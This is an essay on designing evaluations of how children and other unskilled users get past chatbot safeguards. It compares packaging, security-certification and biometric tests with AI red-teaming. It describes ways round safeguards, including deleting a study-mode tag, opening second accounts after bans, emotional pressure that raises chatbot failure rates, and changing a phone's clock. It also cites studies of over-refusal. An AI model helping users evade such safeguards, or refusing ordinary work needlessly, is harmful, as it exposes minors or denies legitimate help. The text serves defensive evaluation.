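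Testers also don't decide when to give up. In the alert test, the institute fixed the length of each conversation in advance, and the tester followed a script for how the persona's disclosures should deepen. A real teenager might have closed the app after the first refusal, or come back every night for a month. Most children also wouldn't read the help pages first, so they would have to discover that the tag can be removed, or hear it from somebody at school.

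For these reasons, an audit's failure rate does not measure the failure rate among users. ChatGPT completed every assignment after testers deleted the tag, but if only one teenager in ten deletes it, Study Hours would fail for about 10% of the teenagers who have them. OpenAI could measure this share from its own records. It cited such records in response to criticism of its crisis referrals, telling Fried that its larger-scale data showed more under-18 users seeing hotline information during the test period. The institute instead measured the share of messages needing a referral that got one. The number of users who see a hotline can rise while ChatGPT misses a larger share of those who need it, for example if more teenagers in crisis start using the product.

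Small samples add to the uncertainty. CCDH used three accounts, and another audit, Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, used a single simulated teen account, though it also found weak age checks and delays before protections took effect. The institute sent far more prompts, but many came from the same few accounts, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area. If ChatGPT treats an account differently because of its history, testing a second account would be more useful than sending 400 more prompts from the first. The institute also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. This omission hardly matters for judging whether ChatGPT finished a problem set, but it could matter a good deal for judging whether a reply to a distressed 13-year-old was good enough.

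## Existing test methods that specify an unskilled attacker

For decades, US regulators have judged child-resistant packaging, such as the cap on a medicine bottle, by how well it stops real children. Testers recruit children and give each child ten minutes to open the package. This shows how far actual children get, which the persona audits could not show because adults played the children.

### The test for child-resistant packaging

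The eCFR regulation *Poison Prevention Packaging* covers products such as aspirin, turpentine and most prescription drugs. It defines child-resistant packaging as packaging that is "significantly difficult for children under 5 years of age to open", but does not require it to stop every such child from opening it.

The children in the test are between 42 and 51 months old. A tester takes two of them to a quiet place they know, such as a room at their nursery school, gives each child an identical package and asks them to open it. They have five minutes. They may talk, watch each other and bang the package on the floor, but may not try each other's package. If a child gets bored and stops, the tester gently encourages them to keep trying.

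If either child hasn't opened their package after five minutes, the tester opens another one in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. The tester also tells any child who hasn't tried using their teeth that they may. The children then get another five minutes. At the end, the tester tells them never to open such packages when they are alone.

According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, a package passes the child-resistance test if at least 85% of children fail to open it in the first five minutes and at least 80% fail over the full ten. Testers start with 50 children. The package passes if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in total. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes or 15 or more in total. If the result falls in between, testers add 50 children at a time, up to 200,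 when the passing limits are 30 openings in the first five minutes and 40 in total. The previous version of the test called for 200 children, according to the Federal Register (1995).

The limits for the first 50 children are strict because a small group may open few packages by chance. If a fifth of all children could open a package within ten minutes, a group of 50 would open five or fewer only about 5% of the time. This calculation treats the children as independent, but they aren't quite. When one child works out the cap and the other copies, one discovery leads to two openings.

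The pass mark allows up to 20% of children to succeed within ten minutes. Because this limits the cumulative success rate, testers don't need to count tries or estimate how likely each one is to work.

Fixing the time makes packages easy to compare, but it means the result doesn't predict what happens at home. Some children would lose interest within a minute without an adult urging them on, while others could spend a whole afternoon trying to open the package and use scissors.

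The demonstration tests what happens when a child can copy a method. A package that relied on children not guessing the trick would fail. Some online safeguards would fail too. For example, a teenager who has seen a friend delete the tag that starts ChatGPT's Study mode can copy them. However, the second half of the packaging test adds both a demonstration and extra time, so testers can't tell which of them helped. To find out, they would need a second group of children who got ten minutes without a demonstration.

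For tablets in individual units, such as blister packs, a test counts as a failure if the child gets at more than eight units, or at the amount that could seriously harm a child weighing 25 pounds (11.4 kg), whichever is lower. A chatbot tester could likewise decide in advance how much of a harmful answer counts as a failure of the safeguard.

Most packages must also pass a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. At least 90% of them have to open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close a second one within a minute. Without this test, a manufacturer could pass by gluing the cap on. Similarly, an AI developer could pass a safeguard test by making a chatbot refuse almost everything.

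Adults can also defeat the packaging by not closing it properly. When the commission's staff can't tell whether an adult has closed a package properly, they give it to children. If the children open more than a fifth of these packages, each package beyond that fifth counts as a failure in the adult test. Parental controls need a similar check, because a control that most parents set up wrongly will protect few children, even if it is hard to break.

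A safeguard can be worth having even if a fifth of children can defeat it. In its consent form for adult volunteers, the commission estimates that child-resistant packaging on prescription medicines may have saved more than 350 children's lives since 1974.

Testing a chatbot this way would be harder, because a child can safely struggle with an empty bottle, but a chatbot's replies could do real harm. Age checks are easier to test, because a tester can remove whatever they restrict access to.

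### How security certifiers rate an attack

Security certifiers have a more general way to describe an attacker. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), also published as ISO/IEC 18045, is a manual for laboratories that evaluate the security of computer products. Evaluators give each successful attack points for five factors, and a higher total means the attack demands more of the attacker. One factor is expertise, and its lowest level is the "layman", who has "no particular expertise".

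In one of the manual's examples, an attacker guesses another user's pass number. Users choose four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences such as 4567. If a user picks only four digits, there are 5,026 possibilities, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker who makes five guesses every five minutes never triggers the lock and gets in after about 42 hours on average.

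| Factor | Points available | Guessing the pass number |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (several experts) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to only a few people) | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult) | 0 |
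| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (several bespoke kinds) | 0 |
| Total | | 1 |

The manual also gives a total of 1, though it describes access as "easy", which would add a point. It places the attack below the lowest rating, Basic, although its table rates 0 to 9 points as Basic. Neither inconsistency affects the verdict, because the pass number fails even the least demanding level of certification.

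This attacker is a persistent amateur, with no skill or special tools but enough patience for thousands of guesses. That patience adds only one point to the attack's score. To pass the lowest level, a product must resist every attack that scores below 10. For a layman with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, only time adds points. An attack that takes two months scores 7 and one that takes three months scores 10, so the product would have to resist this attacker for more than two months.

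By that standard, the AI models that experts broke within hours would fail, because an expert who needs seven hours, public information and an ordinary computer scores 6. The scale is also too coarse to show much of the progress the UK AI Security Institute reported, because ten minutes and seven hours both score zero for time. It would not distinguish a child who tries for ten minutes from one who tries all evening.

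A bigger problem is that a high rating may last only until the attack leaks and others can copy it. Suppose experts need five months to find an attack that anyone can then repeat in a minute. Finding it scores 15 for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 21, which is rated High. Once somebody posts the method, a layman can use it and the score falls to zero. The manual acknowledges that an attacker may need little expertise when other people have made attack tools and distributed them freely.

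Evaluators of smart cards deal with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, more than four months of work scores up to 6 points for discovery and 10 for repetition. The extra weight on repetition suits amateurs, most of whom never discover an attack themselves. GlobalPlatform also calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" for connected devices. Stealing the key from one device compromises only that device, unless the thief finds an easy way to steal keys from others.

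The opportunity factor could help score account bans. An attack that uses up at least 100 copies of a product earns 10 points. If evaluators counted accounts as copies, a service that required attackers to go through 100 accounts would leave the Basic range on that factor alone, while one that required five would gain one point.

A rating still can't be used to predict how many people will attack. The manual discusses motivation but does not score it, on the grounds that motivation is hard to turn into a probability except at the extremes. It also warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven".

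### Spoofing tests for face scans

Laboratories that test face scans define an unskilled attacker by budget. *PAD Testing* (2022), by the testing company iBeta, describes how the company's staff try to fool a scan with photos, masks and videos. PAD stands for presentation attack detection, the ability to recognise such tricks.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Layman | More knowledge, with access to specialised materials |
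| Materials budget for each type of attack | $30 | $300 |
| Typical attacks | Photos, paper masks, short videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Attempts in a test of whether the face is live | 900 | 750 |
| Share of attempts that may succeed | 0% | 1% |

The tests follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, but iBeta originally based its levels on a scheme proposed by Stephanie Schuckers, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*. "Level 1" may therefore mean different things at different laboratories, so a buyer comparing their results should check each laboratory's definition.

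Level 1 is less strict than it sounds, because its 900 attempts are split evenly among six types of attack, or 150 each. If all 150 attempts with one type of mask fail, the true success rate for that type could still be as high as 2% (at 95% confidence).

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, allows more failures. Its certification tests products with both cheap and sophisticated attacks. A product reaches the first level if no more than 15% of attempts succeed, and the second if no more than 7% do. An attack that works 15% of the time has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. That may be acceptable for unlocking a phone, because the attacker has to steal the phone first, but a child trying to get past an age check already has the phone.

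In these tests, "layman" describes the attack rather than the person carrying it out. Professional testers make the masks and hold them up to the camera, and the budget limits only their materials. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls for 15 volunteers aged 18 or over, whose faces the testers try to imitate. Using only adults is reasonable for testing whether one adult can pass as another, but it can't show how well a scan judges a 12-year-old's age.

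The boy who drew on a moustache with eyebrow pencil might have passed a scan that had met Level 1, because a liveness test checks whether the scan can tell a live person from a photo or a mask, and he was a live person. The age-verification industry's defence of such tests therefore holds for cartoon faces but not for drawn-on moustaches, which need a separate test of whether make-up changes the estimated age.

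The standard also does not cover many of the methods that children report using. ISO (2023) limits it to attacks at the camera or other sensor and excludes the security of the system as a whole. A product could therefore pass every level even if a child could get in with a parent's login or a real adult's face.

iBeta has since extended its scale upwards. A sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, describes a third level with custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and looser limits on money and time. Banks may well need this. For a service worried about 12-year-olds, a level below the first would be more useful, with make-up, odd camera angles and repeated scans.

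### A safety case for misuse safeguards

None of these methods converts an attacker's effort into an amount of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an AI developer might do so. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one is for a hypothetical developer whose AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm.

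Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards a particular harm. Members of a red team then try to get the model to answer them. They may reword the requests, start with the easiest ones, search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. The developer records how many requests each member has got answered against the time spent evading the safeguards, which gives a "safeguard evasion cost" curve for each person.

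Bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check and open a new account. If that takes two days, the developer adds six days to the total of a tester who triggers three bans. The developer then combines everyone's curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

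The next step is to estimate the chance that a novice succeeds in causing the harm after a given amount of work. Clymer and colleagues call this the time-cost curve. The developer draws one curve for a world without the AI model and another for the model without safeguards. To get the curve with safeguards, the developer adds the time spent evading them. If *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards, where *Q* is the number of requests a day, and evading the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

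*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

The novice therefore has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later.

Finally, the developer estimates how long people are willing to keep going. If *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time they will spend, *a* the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage from a success, the expected damage a year is

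*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The risk that the AI model adds is *R* with the safeguarded model minus *R* with no model at all. (The formula printed in the paper for the second case uses the curve for the model without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

In an invented example, a novice needs 100 answers and then has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, the novice gets five answers a day, so getting all 100 takes 20 days. The red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards adds 30 days. There are 100 attempts a year.

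| | Days needed | Share willing to work that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 200 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 40% | 4 |
| Model with safeguards | 50 | 10% | 1 |

The safeguards cut the added risk from 3.9 successes a year to 0.9 because most people give up before the 50 days are over, even though the task is still possible. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak, the extra 30 days disappear and the expected number of successes returns to four.

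The developer therefore keeps the red team working after launch and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was quick enough. They call their model a toy, and the three-month figure depends on parameters they describe as highly uncertain.

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Their model therefore excludes a child who tries for ten minutes, rather than treating that child as low risk. This makes sense for a harm that takes weeks of work, but not for one that a single answer can cause, because a month to fix a weakness doesn't help once the child has the answer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their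 argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving harms for future work.

The red team differs from children too. The developer hires people for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. The team is deliberately more skilled than any novice, so it should overestimate the risk. If it can't push the estimate over the limit, the developer can be fairly confident that the real risk is below it. But experts could probably get a single answer from most chatbots quickly, so the same approach might fail every product for children without showing which is safest. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

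Comparing the time needed with the time a person will spend still works for children. When one answer is enough, a child succeeds if getting past the safeguard takes less time than the child is willing to spend. Suppose it takes five minutes with a friend's trick and an hour without it, and every child gives up after ten minutes. Then the share of children who succeed equals the share who know the trick.

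### What official standards ask of AI products for schools

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges. The department updated them in January 2026, mainly for developers and suppliers. Several of the standards concern pupils who try to get around safeguards:

- Products should offer "robust protection against 'jailbreaking'" by users who want prohibited material.
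- Filters should work throughout a conversation, in several languages and despite common misspellings. They should also work on a pupil's own device when the pupil uses a school account.
- Time limits should include hard limits that a pupil can't bypass and that only a teacher or administrator can reset.
- A pupil should see a full solution only after a genuine attempt, and should meet "friction" or need a teacher's approval before switching to a mode that gives solutions more readily.

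The department also expects suppliers to test new versions before release, to involve children in testing and to cover a "diverse and realistic range of potential users". But the standards don't specify how to test resistance to jailbreaking, including the attacker's skill level, the number of attempts or amount of time, and the pass mark. A supplier that hired a red team for a month and one that asked a teacher to type in ten rude questions could both call their products robust.

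This seems to be partly a choice. An earlier version of the Department for Education's guidance described its expectations as focused on outcomes, without prescribing how to meet them. That leaves suppliers free to find better safeguards as the technology changes. The packaging regulation also leaves the design of the cap to manufacturers, but it sets a precise test for how many children a package must stop.

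The time limits show how hard it is to require an outcome without specifying a test. Testers can prove that a pupil can bypass a limit, but they can't prove that no pupil ever will, however many failed attempts they record. The word "friction" is also too vague. ChatGPT for Teens is a consumer product, but if a school product let pupils leave its tutoring mode by deleting a tag, the supplier could argue that having to delete it counted as friction.

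Suppliers have begun to assess themselves. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI*, a document about an AI product for schools, rates the product as "Aligned" with the security standard and cites strong protection measures, regular updates and robust authentication. These may be good, but a school can't tell from the descriptions how many pupils would get past them. The department is also working with the University of Oxford on an online resource to explain the standards, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites visual examples of imagined products and interactions. These could help developers understand the standards, but they wouldn't let a school compare how well two products resist jailbreaking.

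A test for schools would also need an equivalent of the adult packaging test, to catch products that block too much. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), guidance on school filters, warns against "over blocking" that unreasonably restricts what children can learn. It cites a 2010 finding by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, that pupils in schools with "managed" systems knew more about staying safe than those in schools with "locked down" systems. Other differences between the schools may partly explain this, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the strictest filter is the safest.

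The monitoring standards could be more useful for testing than the security standards. The department expects products to record prompts and responses, and to report both successful and attempted access to prohibited content. A pupil's school account would record every failed attempt made on it before a success, which neither the surveys of children nor the jailbreak forums can provide.

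## Designing an evaluation that represents persistent amateurs

An evaluation of persistent amateurs can draw on the packaging test, which gives real children a fixed time to open a package, and on safeguard evasion curves, which track each attacker's progress over time. It also has to allow for second accounts, rival services and participants who lose interest and leave.

### Users, goals and budgets

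Testers should first decide which users they expect and what each of them wants, because a safeguard that stops one may do nothing about another. For a chatbot that teenagers use, the list might look like this:

| User | Goal | Who takes part | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 11 to 13 | A game with an age limit | Children, with a harmless stand-in for the game | 20 minutes, with their own and a family device |
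| Teenager with homework due | A finished assignment | Teenagers, with ordinary schoolwork | 30 minutes, two accounts |
| Teenager who wants risky advice | An answer about drugs or dieting | Simulated users and trained adults | Several sessions over three weeks |
| Adult hobbyist | Any answer the chatbot refuses | Adult volunteers | Two hours, three accounts |

These budgets are rough suggestions, and a developer with usage records could set better ones. Any limit on tries should be high enough that most participants give up before reaching it. Otherwise, the result will depend mainly on the limit. If testers record the time of each event, one long session can show what would have happened in a shorter one.

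Some safeguards work too slowly to test in a single session. OpenAI's age prediction can take two weeks, so testers would have to bring people back to the same accounts for at least that long. Testers should also continue the test after a ban and record how long each participant takes to return on another account.

The pass mark should depend on how serious the harm could be, and testers should set it before they see any results. The Youth AI Safety Institute expects a chatbot to recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, because missing one could be fatal. A school might accept a much lower pass mark for a homework safeguard.

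### Testing with children

Adults can agree to try almost anything legal, but testers can't ask a 12-year-old to extract advice about self-harm. They can instead ask the child to get past a safeguard that protects something harmless. For example, testers could put a picture of a cartoon fox behind an age check, or instruct a chatbot not to reveal the name of an imaginary school's hamster.

A stand-in works well for testing an age check or a time limit, because these work the same way whatever content is behind them. It works less well for testing refusals, because a chatbot may have been trained to refuse requests about self-harm, while only one line in its instructions protects the hamster's name. Testers can check how much this matters by giving adults both tasks. If 40% of the adults get the hamster's name but only 5% get the forbidden advice, the children's results on the hamster task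 are weak evidence of how well the real safeguard works.

Parents need to consent, and children need to agree for themselves. Children should also be able to stop at any point without losing their payment, so this test should omit the packaging test's encouragement to keep trying. A supervisor used to working with children should be present. The test should run on a separate copy of the product, where a child who gets past the safeguard finds only the fox.

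Testers should tell children in advance what they will report to parents. Children who expect testers to report every trick may hide the ones they normally use. Testers can reasonably promise to keep ordinary rule-breaking private, but to get help if a child seems to be in danger.

Children may also learn a method in the test and later use it at home. Testers could show them only a method that works on the test copy, though an invented method may be easier than a real one. Or they could wait until the developer has blocked the real method, but that may take months. Asking a 14-year-old not to use the method at home is worth doing, but probably won't achieve much.

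Parents who agree to such a study may supervise their children more closely than other parents do. Testers should therefore record which controls each family uses and compare the families with those in a national survey.

### Calibrating simulated users

Much of the testing will have to use simulated users. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a subset of the tasks, both easy and hard, and reporting whether the main conclusions stay the same. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulated user and another to test it. Otherwise the simulated user may learn to imitate only the people in the first set.

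Attempts to make simulated users more realistic can backfire. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated customer's instructions to correct the faults they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial of 50 tasks.

Testers can't rely on a single correction factor for results from simulated users. In *Lost in Simulation*, on some customer-service tasks, an AI agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. A correction worked out on the easier tasks would move the estimate for the hardest ones in the wrong direction.

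Simulated users should also react to refusals as people do. If 40 of 100 real participants quit after the first refusal, 35 reword the request and 25 start a new chat, the simulated users should divide about the same way. One model may not produce all three reactions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed much of the variety in real behaviour. Combining pairs of simulated users that behaved differently from each other helped narrow the gap with real users.

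With simulated users, testers can also copy a conversation at the moment the chatbot refuses and continue each copy differently, which wouldn't work with people. *SAFE-Teen* did this with 18 chatbots. The simulated teenager accepted the chatbot's limit in one copy and kept asking, using emotional pressure, in another. This pressure raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and by 9.7 points for advice about medication. When the chatbots had instructions saying that the user was a teenager, the increases were 4.0 and 7.7 points.

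Because the copies were identical up to that moment, the difference is good evidence that persistence weakens these safeguards.

### Known methods and other services

Friends are the most common source of tricks for getting past age checks, and a test in which everyone works alone leaves them out. Testers should show a known method to a random half of the participants and give both halves the same amount of time. The method could be whatever a non-specialist finds in an hour of searching forums and video sites.

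If *k* is the share of real users who know the method, the expected success rate is

*k* × (success rate when shown) + (1 − *k*) × (success rate when not shown)

Suppose 18% of participants succeed on their own and 70% succeed after seeing the method. If 30% of users know the method, about 34% of those who try will get through. If a popular video raises the share who know it to 80%, about 60% will get through. Surveys can estimate this share, *k*, but testers would need to repeat them because *k* can change within days.

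Participants should also be free to use other tools. Testers can provide a second chatbot with weaker safeguards, or a phone without parental controls, and record who uses it. They should then report how many people got past the safeguard being tested and how many got what they wanted by any route. Developers are mainly responsible for the first number, though parents may care more about the second.

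### Grading the result

Many replies fall between a full refusal and a complete answer. Clymer and colleagues suggest scoring each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This scale suits long projects better than requests from children, because half an answer to a child's question about extreme dieting may be enough to cause harm.

Treating partial failures as passes can make an improvement look much larger than it was. In *SAFE-Teen*, when chatbots were told that the user was a teenager, the share of replies that completely failed to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the share of partly adequate replies rose from 42% to 67%, which implies that fully adequate ones rose only from about 4% to 18%.

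Severity should also affect the verdict. On the Youth AI Safety Institute's scale, a severe harm gets the worst rating even if it is rare, while a negligible harm never rates worse than "Low". The institute also considers how many young people use a product and whether a family can turn off the risky feature.

People should check a sample of the grades a model assigns, because a few wrong grades can change the conclusion when a test finds only 18 successes. The model that graded the *SAFE-Teen* conversations matched the clinicians' majority verdict 91% of the time, but most of those verdicts were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 verdicts about how well a chatbot had responded, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

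### What to do about people who quit

Suppose 100 adults try to get past a safeguard for up to 30 minutes:

| Minutes | Trying at the start | Succeeded | Quit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 100 | 6 | 34 | 6% |
| 10–20 | 60 | 6 | 24 | 10% |
| 20–30 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 20% |

Of the 100 participants, 18 succeeded, 58 quit and 24 were still trying when time ran out, so the observed success rate is 18%. If the participants made 900 tries in total, the success rate per try was only 2%, which makes the safeguards look much safer. Testers should therefore report the share of users who succeed.

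The observed rate would have been higher if nobody had quit. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a trial, and often use the Kaplan–Meier method to deal with it. The method multiplies together the chances of failing in each period, using only the people still taking part. Here they are 94%, 90% and 80%, so the estimated success rate is

1 − 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 32.3%

This simple version treats people as quitting at the end of each period, so exact times would give a better estimate.

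Two shortcuts give worse answers. Leaving out the quitters gives 18 successes among 42 people, or 42.9%, but it discards evidence, because someone who leaves after ten minutes had not succeeded by then. Counting all the quitters as successes gives 76%. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) warns against both mistakes in another field, detecting sudden changes in data.

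The 32.3% figure assumes that participants who quit would have done as well as those who stayed. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the same method to estimate how long AI models stay safe in conversation, but all its conversations ended after ten turns, regardless of how close they were to failure. A participant's decision to quit may depend heavily on how close the conversation seems to failure.

Statisticians call this problem informative censoring. *From Multi-site Kaplan-Meier Curves to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) compares it to a trial in which researchers stop following patients once they receive a treatment given based on their outlook. The patients who remain are no longer typical of the whole group.

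The overall figure depends on what we assume about the quitters. It would be 25.3% if their chance of success in each later period was half that of the people who stayed, and 45.3% if it was double, perhaps because the most able people got bored first. The success rate in the table rises from 6% to 20%, which could mean that people learned as they went. It could also mean that those with the least chance of success left early, in which case 32.3% is too high.

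Testers can check this assumption by offering a random half of the adults a bonus for staying the full 30 minutes, whether or not they succeed. If about 32% of that half succeed, the assumption looks reasonable, but a figure near 18% would suggest that the quitters had little chance of succeeding. This experiment should include only adults, because a bonus would pressure children to continue.

The 18% figure estimates what share of people like these would get through in half an hour if they were free to leave, so it is better for predicting how many users a product will fail to stop. The 32.3% figure estimates what share would get through if something kept them trying, such as an assignment due that evening. It also helps testers compare two safeguards when one is harder to beat and the other is only more tedious. Neither figure includes displacement, which is when people quit and get the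 same content from another service. If 20 of the 58 quitters did that, 38% of the participants got what they wanted.

Estimates from 100 participants are not very precise. By the usual approximations, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 27% for the observed rate and 19% to 46% for the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Testers would need about 200 people per safeguard to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that stops 90% of participants from one that stops 80%.

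### Do experts already cover amateurs?

Clymer and colleagues treat their red team's results as an upper limit on what a novice can do. This relies on a version of the assumption that a safeguard that holds against experts will also hold against amateurs.

The argument works if the experts want the same thing as the amateur, can take all the same actions and try at least as hard. For example, if 20 specialists have spent months trying to get help with a biological weapon and failed, a novice working alone on the same requests will very probably fail too, so testing novices as well would add little.

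Amateurs often want help with something other than weapons. A red team that concentrates on weapons may never test whether a chatbot will offer a diagnosis or discourage a lonely teenager from talking to anyone else. Of the chatbots in *SAFE-Teen*, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without the teenager instructions, but still failed 14.0% of the time. Testing its resistance to weapons requests would not have revealed those failures.

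Amateurs also try things that experts don't. Some of the novices in the fake news experiment used a pretext not found in any of hundreds of published jailbreaks. Suppose one amateur in 500 thinks of a working approach that no expert would. A test with 100 amateurs has only an 18% chance of including anyone who thinks of it, but among 100,000 amateur users, about 200 will. A red team with varied backgrounds, which Clymer and colleagues recommend, only partly solves this problem.

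The number of amateurs matters even when experts are better at everything. If 20 experts all fail, a similar expert's chance of success could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If an amateur's chance is a thousand times smaller than that, a million amateurs will produce about 140 successes, and anyone who succeeds can post the method. Clymer and colleagues recognise that the number of people looking for weaknesses grows after launch.

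Experts who test only the model will miss weaknesses in the product around it. For example, a parent may set a schedule for when the product can be used, which a teenager can get around by changing the phone's clock.

A developer can test whether experts can stand in for amateurs by giving both groups the same product, goals and budgets. If the experts do at least as well on every goal, the developer can use them as a conservative substitute until the product changes. If amateurs do better on any goal, the developer should keep testing that goal with amateurs.

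### Should testers concentrate on catastrophic misuse?

Even if amateurs find different weaknesses, testers may have more important work to do than looking for them. Suppose a sum of money could either make an attack that kills a million people less likely by one in 100,000, which would save ten lives on average, or stop 500 children from seeing a violent video. Most people would choose the first. Many of the children could also find the video elsewhere, while detailed help with a pathogen is harder to replace.

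That is a good argument when the same people and money could do either job, but often they can't. Testing whether teenagers can leave a tutoring mode doesn't require a specialist in biological misuse, and 100 volunteers working for half an hour each take up 50 hours in total. The first 50 hours of a new kind of test will probably find more than another 50 hours of a test that has already run for thousands of hours. A violent video is also a one-sided example, because some harms to young users are fatal.

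A developer that can afford only one testing programme, and whose model could help with a catastrophic attack, should still put catastrophic misuse first. But for a company that sells a product to teenagers, testing how they get around its safeguards is part of the cost of selling it, and need not come out of the budget for weapons testing.

The two kinds of testing also overlap. OpenAI relies on account bans to slow down people who seek help with weapons, and a test in which amateurs try to return after a ban would measure how well those bans work.

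### What stricter safeguards cost

Testers who find a weakness will usually recommend a stricter safeguard, which also affects innocent users. They should therefore test every proposed change on those users too, just as the child-resistant packaging test includes adults.

On some subjects, models rarely refuse ordinary users unnecessarily. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages and found overall refusal rates between 0% and 0.44%. The highest rates for a single language were GPT-4o's in Zulu (2.0%) and Swahili (1.5%). No model refused in English, so an English-only test would have missed these refusals.

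Models can refuse researchers much more often when their work is close to a forbidden subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design, in sets of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the protein or its source was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Models that refused more often were not reliably better at telling risky questions from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless questions from its rate on the riskiest ones, so a model would score 1 if it refused only the riskiest questions and 0 if it refused everything. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

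The score also has a weakness, because even the riskiest questions described legitimate research and refusing them was not always right. It is still more informative than a refusal rate alone. Testers of a product for teenagers could similarly compare questions from a student writing about drugs with questions from one planning to take them.

Friction, such as a warning or a delay, can interrupt every user without blocking any of them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) followed 45 people using a browser extension that warned them about risks in chatbot replies. The extension checked 6,674 replies and flagged about two in five. Many flags repeated an earlier concern, but there were still about three separate warning episodes for every ten replies. People who see that many warnings may stop reading them. A developer who adds friction should measure how many people quit in the first week and again a month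 later.

**Bans and monitoring.** In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after an automated system flagged it and human reviewers found that it broke the rules. The reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company found the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, and promised to strengthen it.

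One case can't show how often bans fail. A test could, since the testers would know who had opened each account.

OpenAI has also made its rules for contacting the police more flexible, and O'Leary writes that it would now report the first account. Looser rules will catch more dangerous people but also expose more innocent ones. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning violence, and a monitor flags 90% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 others, so more than 99% of those flagged would be innocent. Human reviewers can clear most of the innocent users, but only by reading their private conversations.

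**Alerts to parents.** Many children say that a message to their parents would deter them, but an alert can also discourage a teenager from asking for help. *SAFE-Teen* notes that adolescents often fear their parents will find out if they tell a health professional about their problems. A teenager with the same fear about ChatGPT may say nothing or switch to a chatbot without alerts. A few teenagers are in danger from the parent who would receive the alert. An evaluation should count the teenagers who stop confiding in the product as well as the alerts that reach parents.

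According to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, the company puts users in the under-18 version when it is not confident of their age. TechRadar reports that many adults mind handing over more personal details to correct the mistake when they are treated as minors. Some adults have no suitable document, and others will leave for a service that doesn't ask. Testers should recruit such people, because a sample of only adults with a passport at hand would make a stronger age check look almost effortless.

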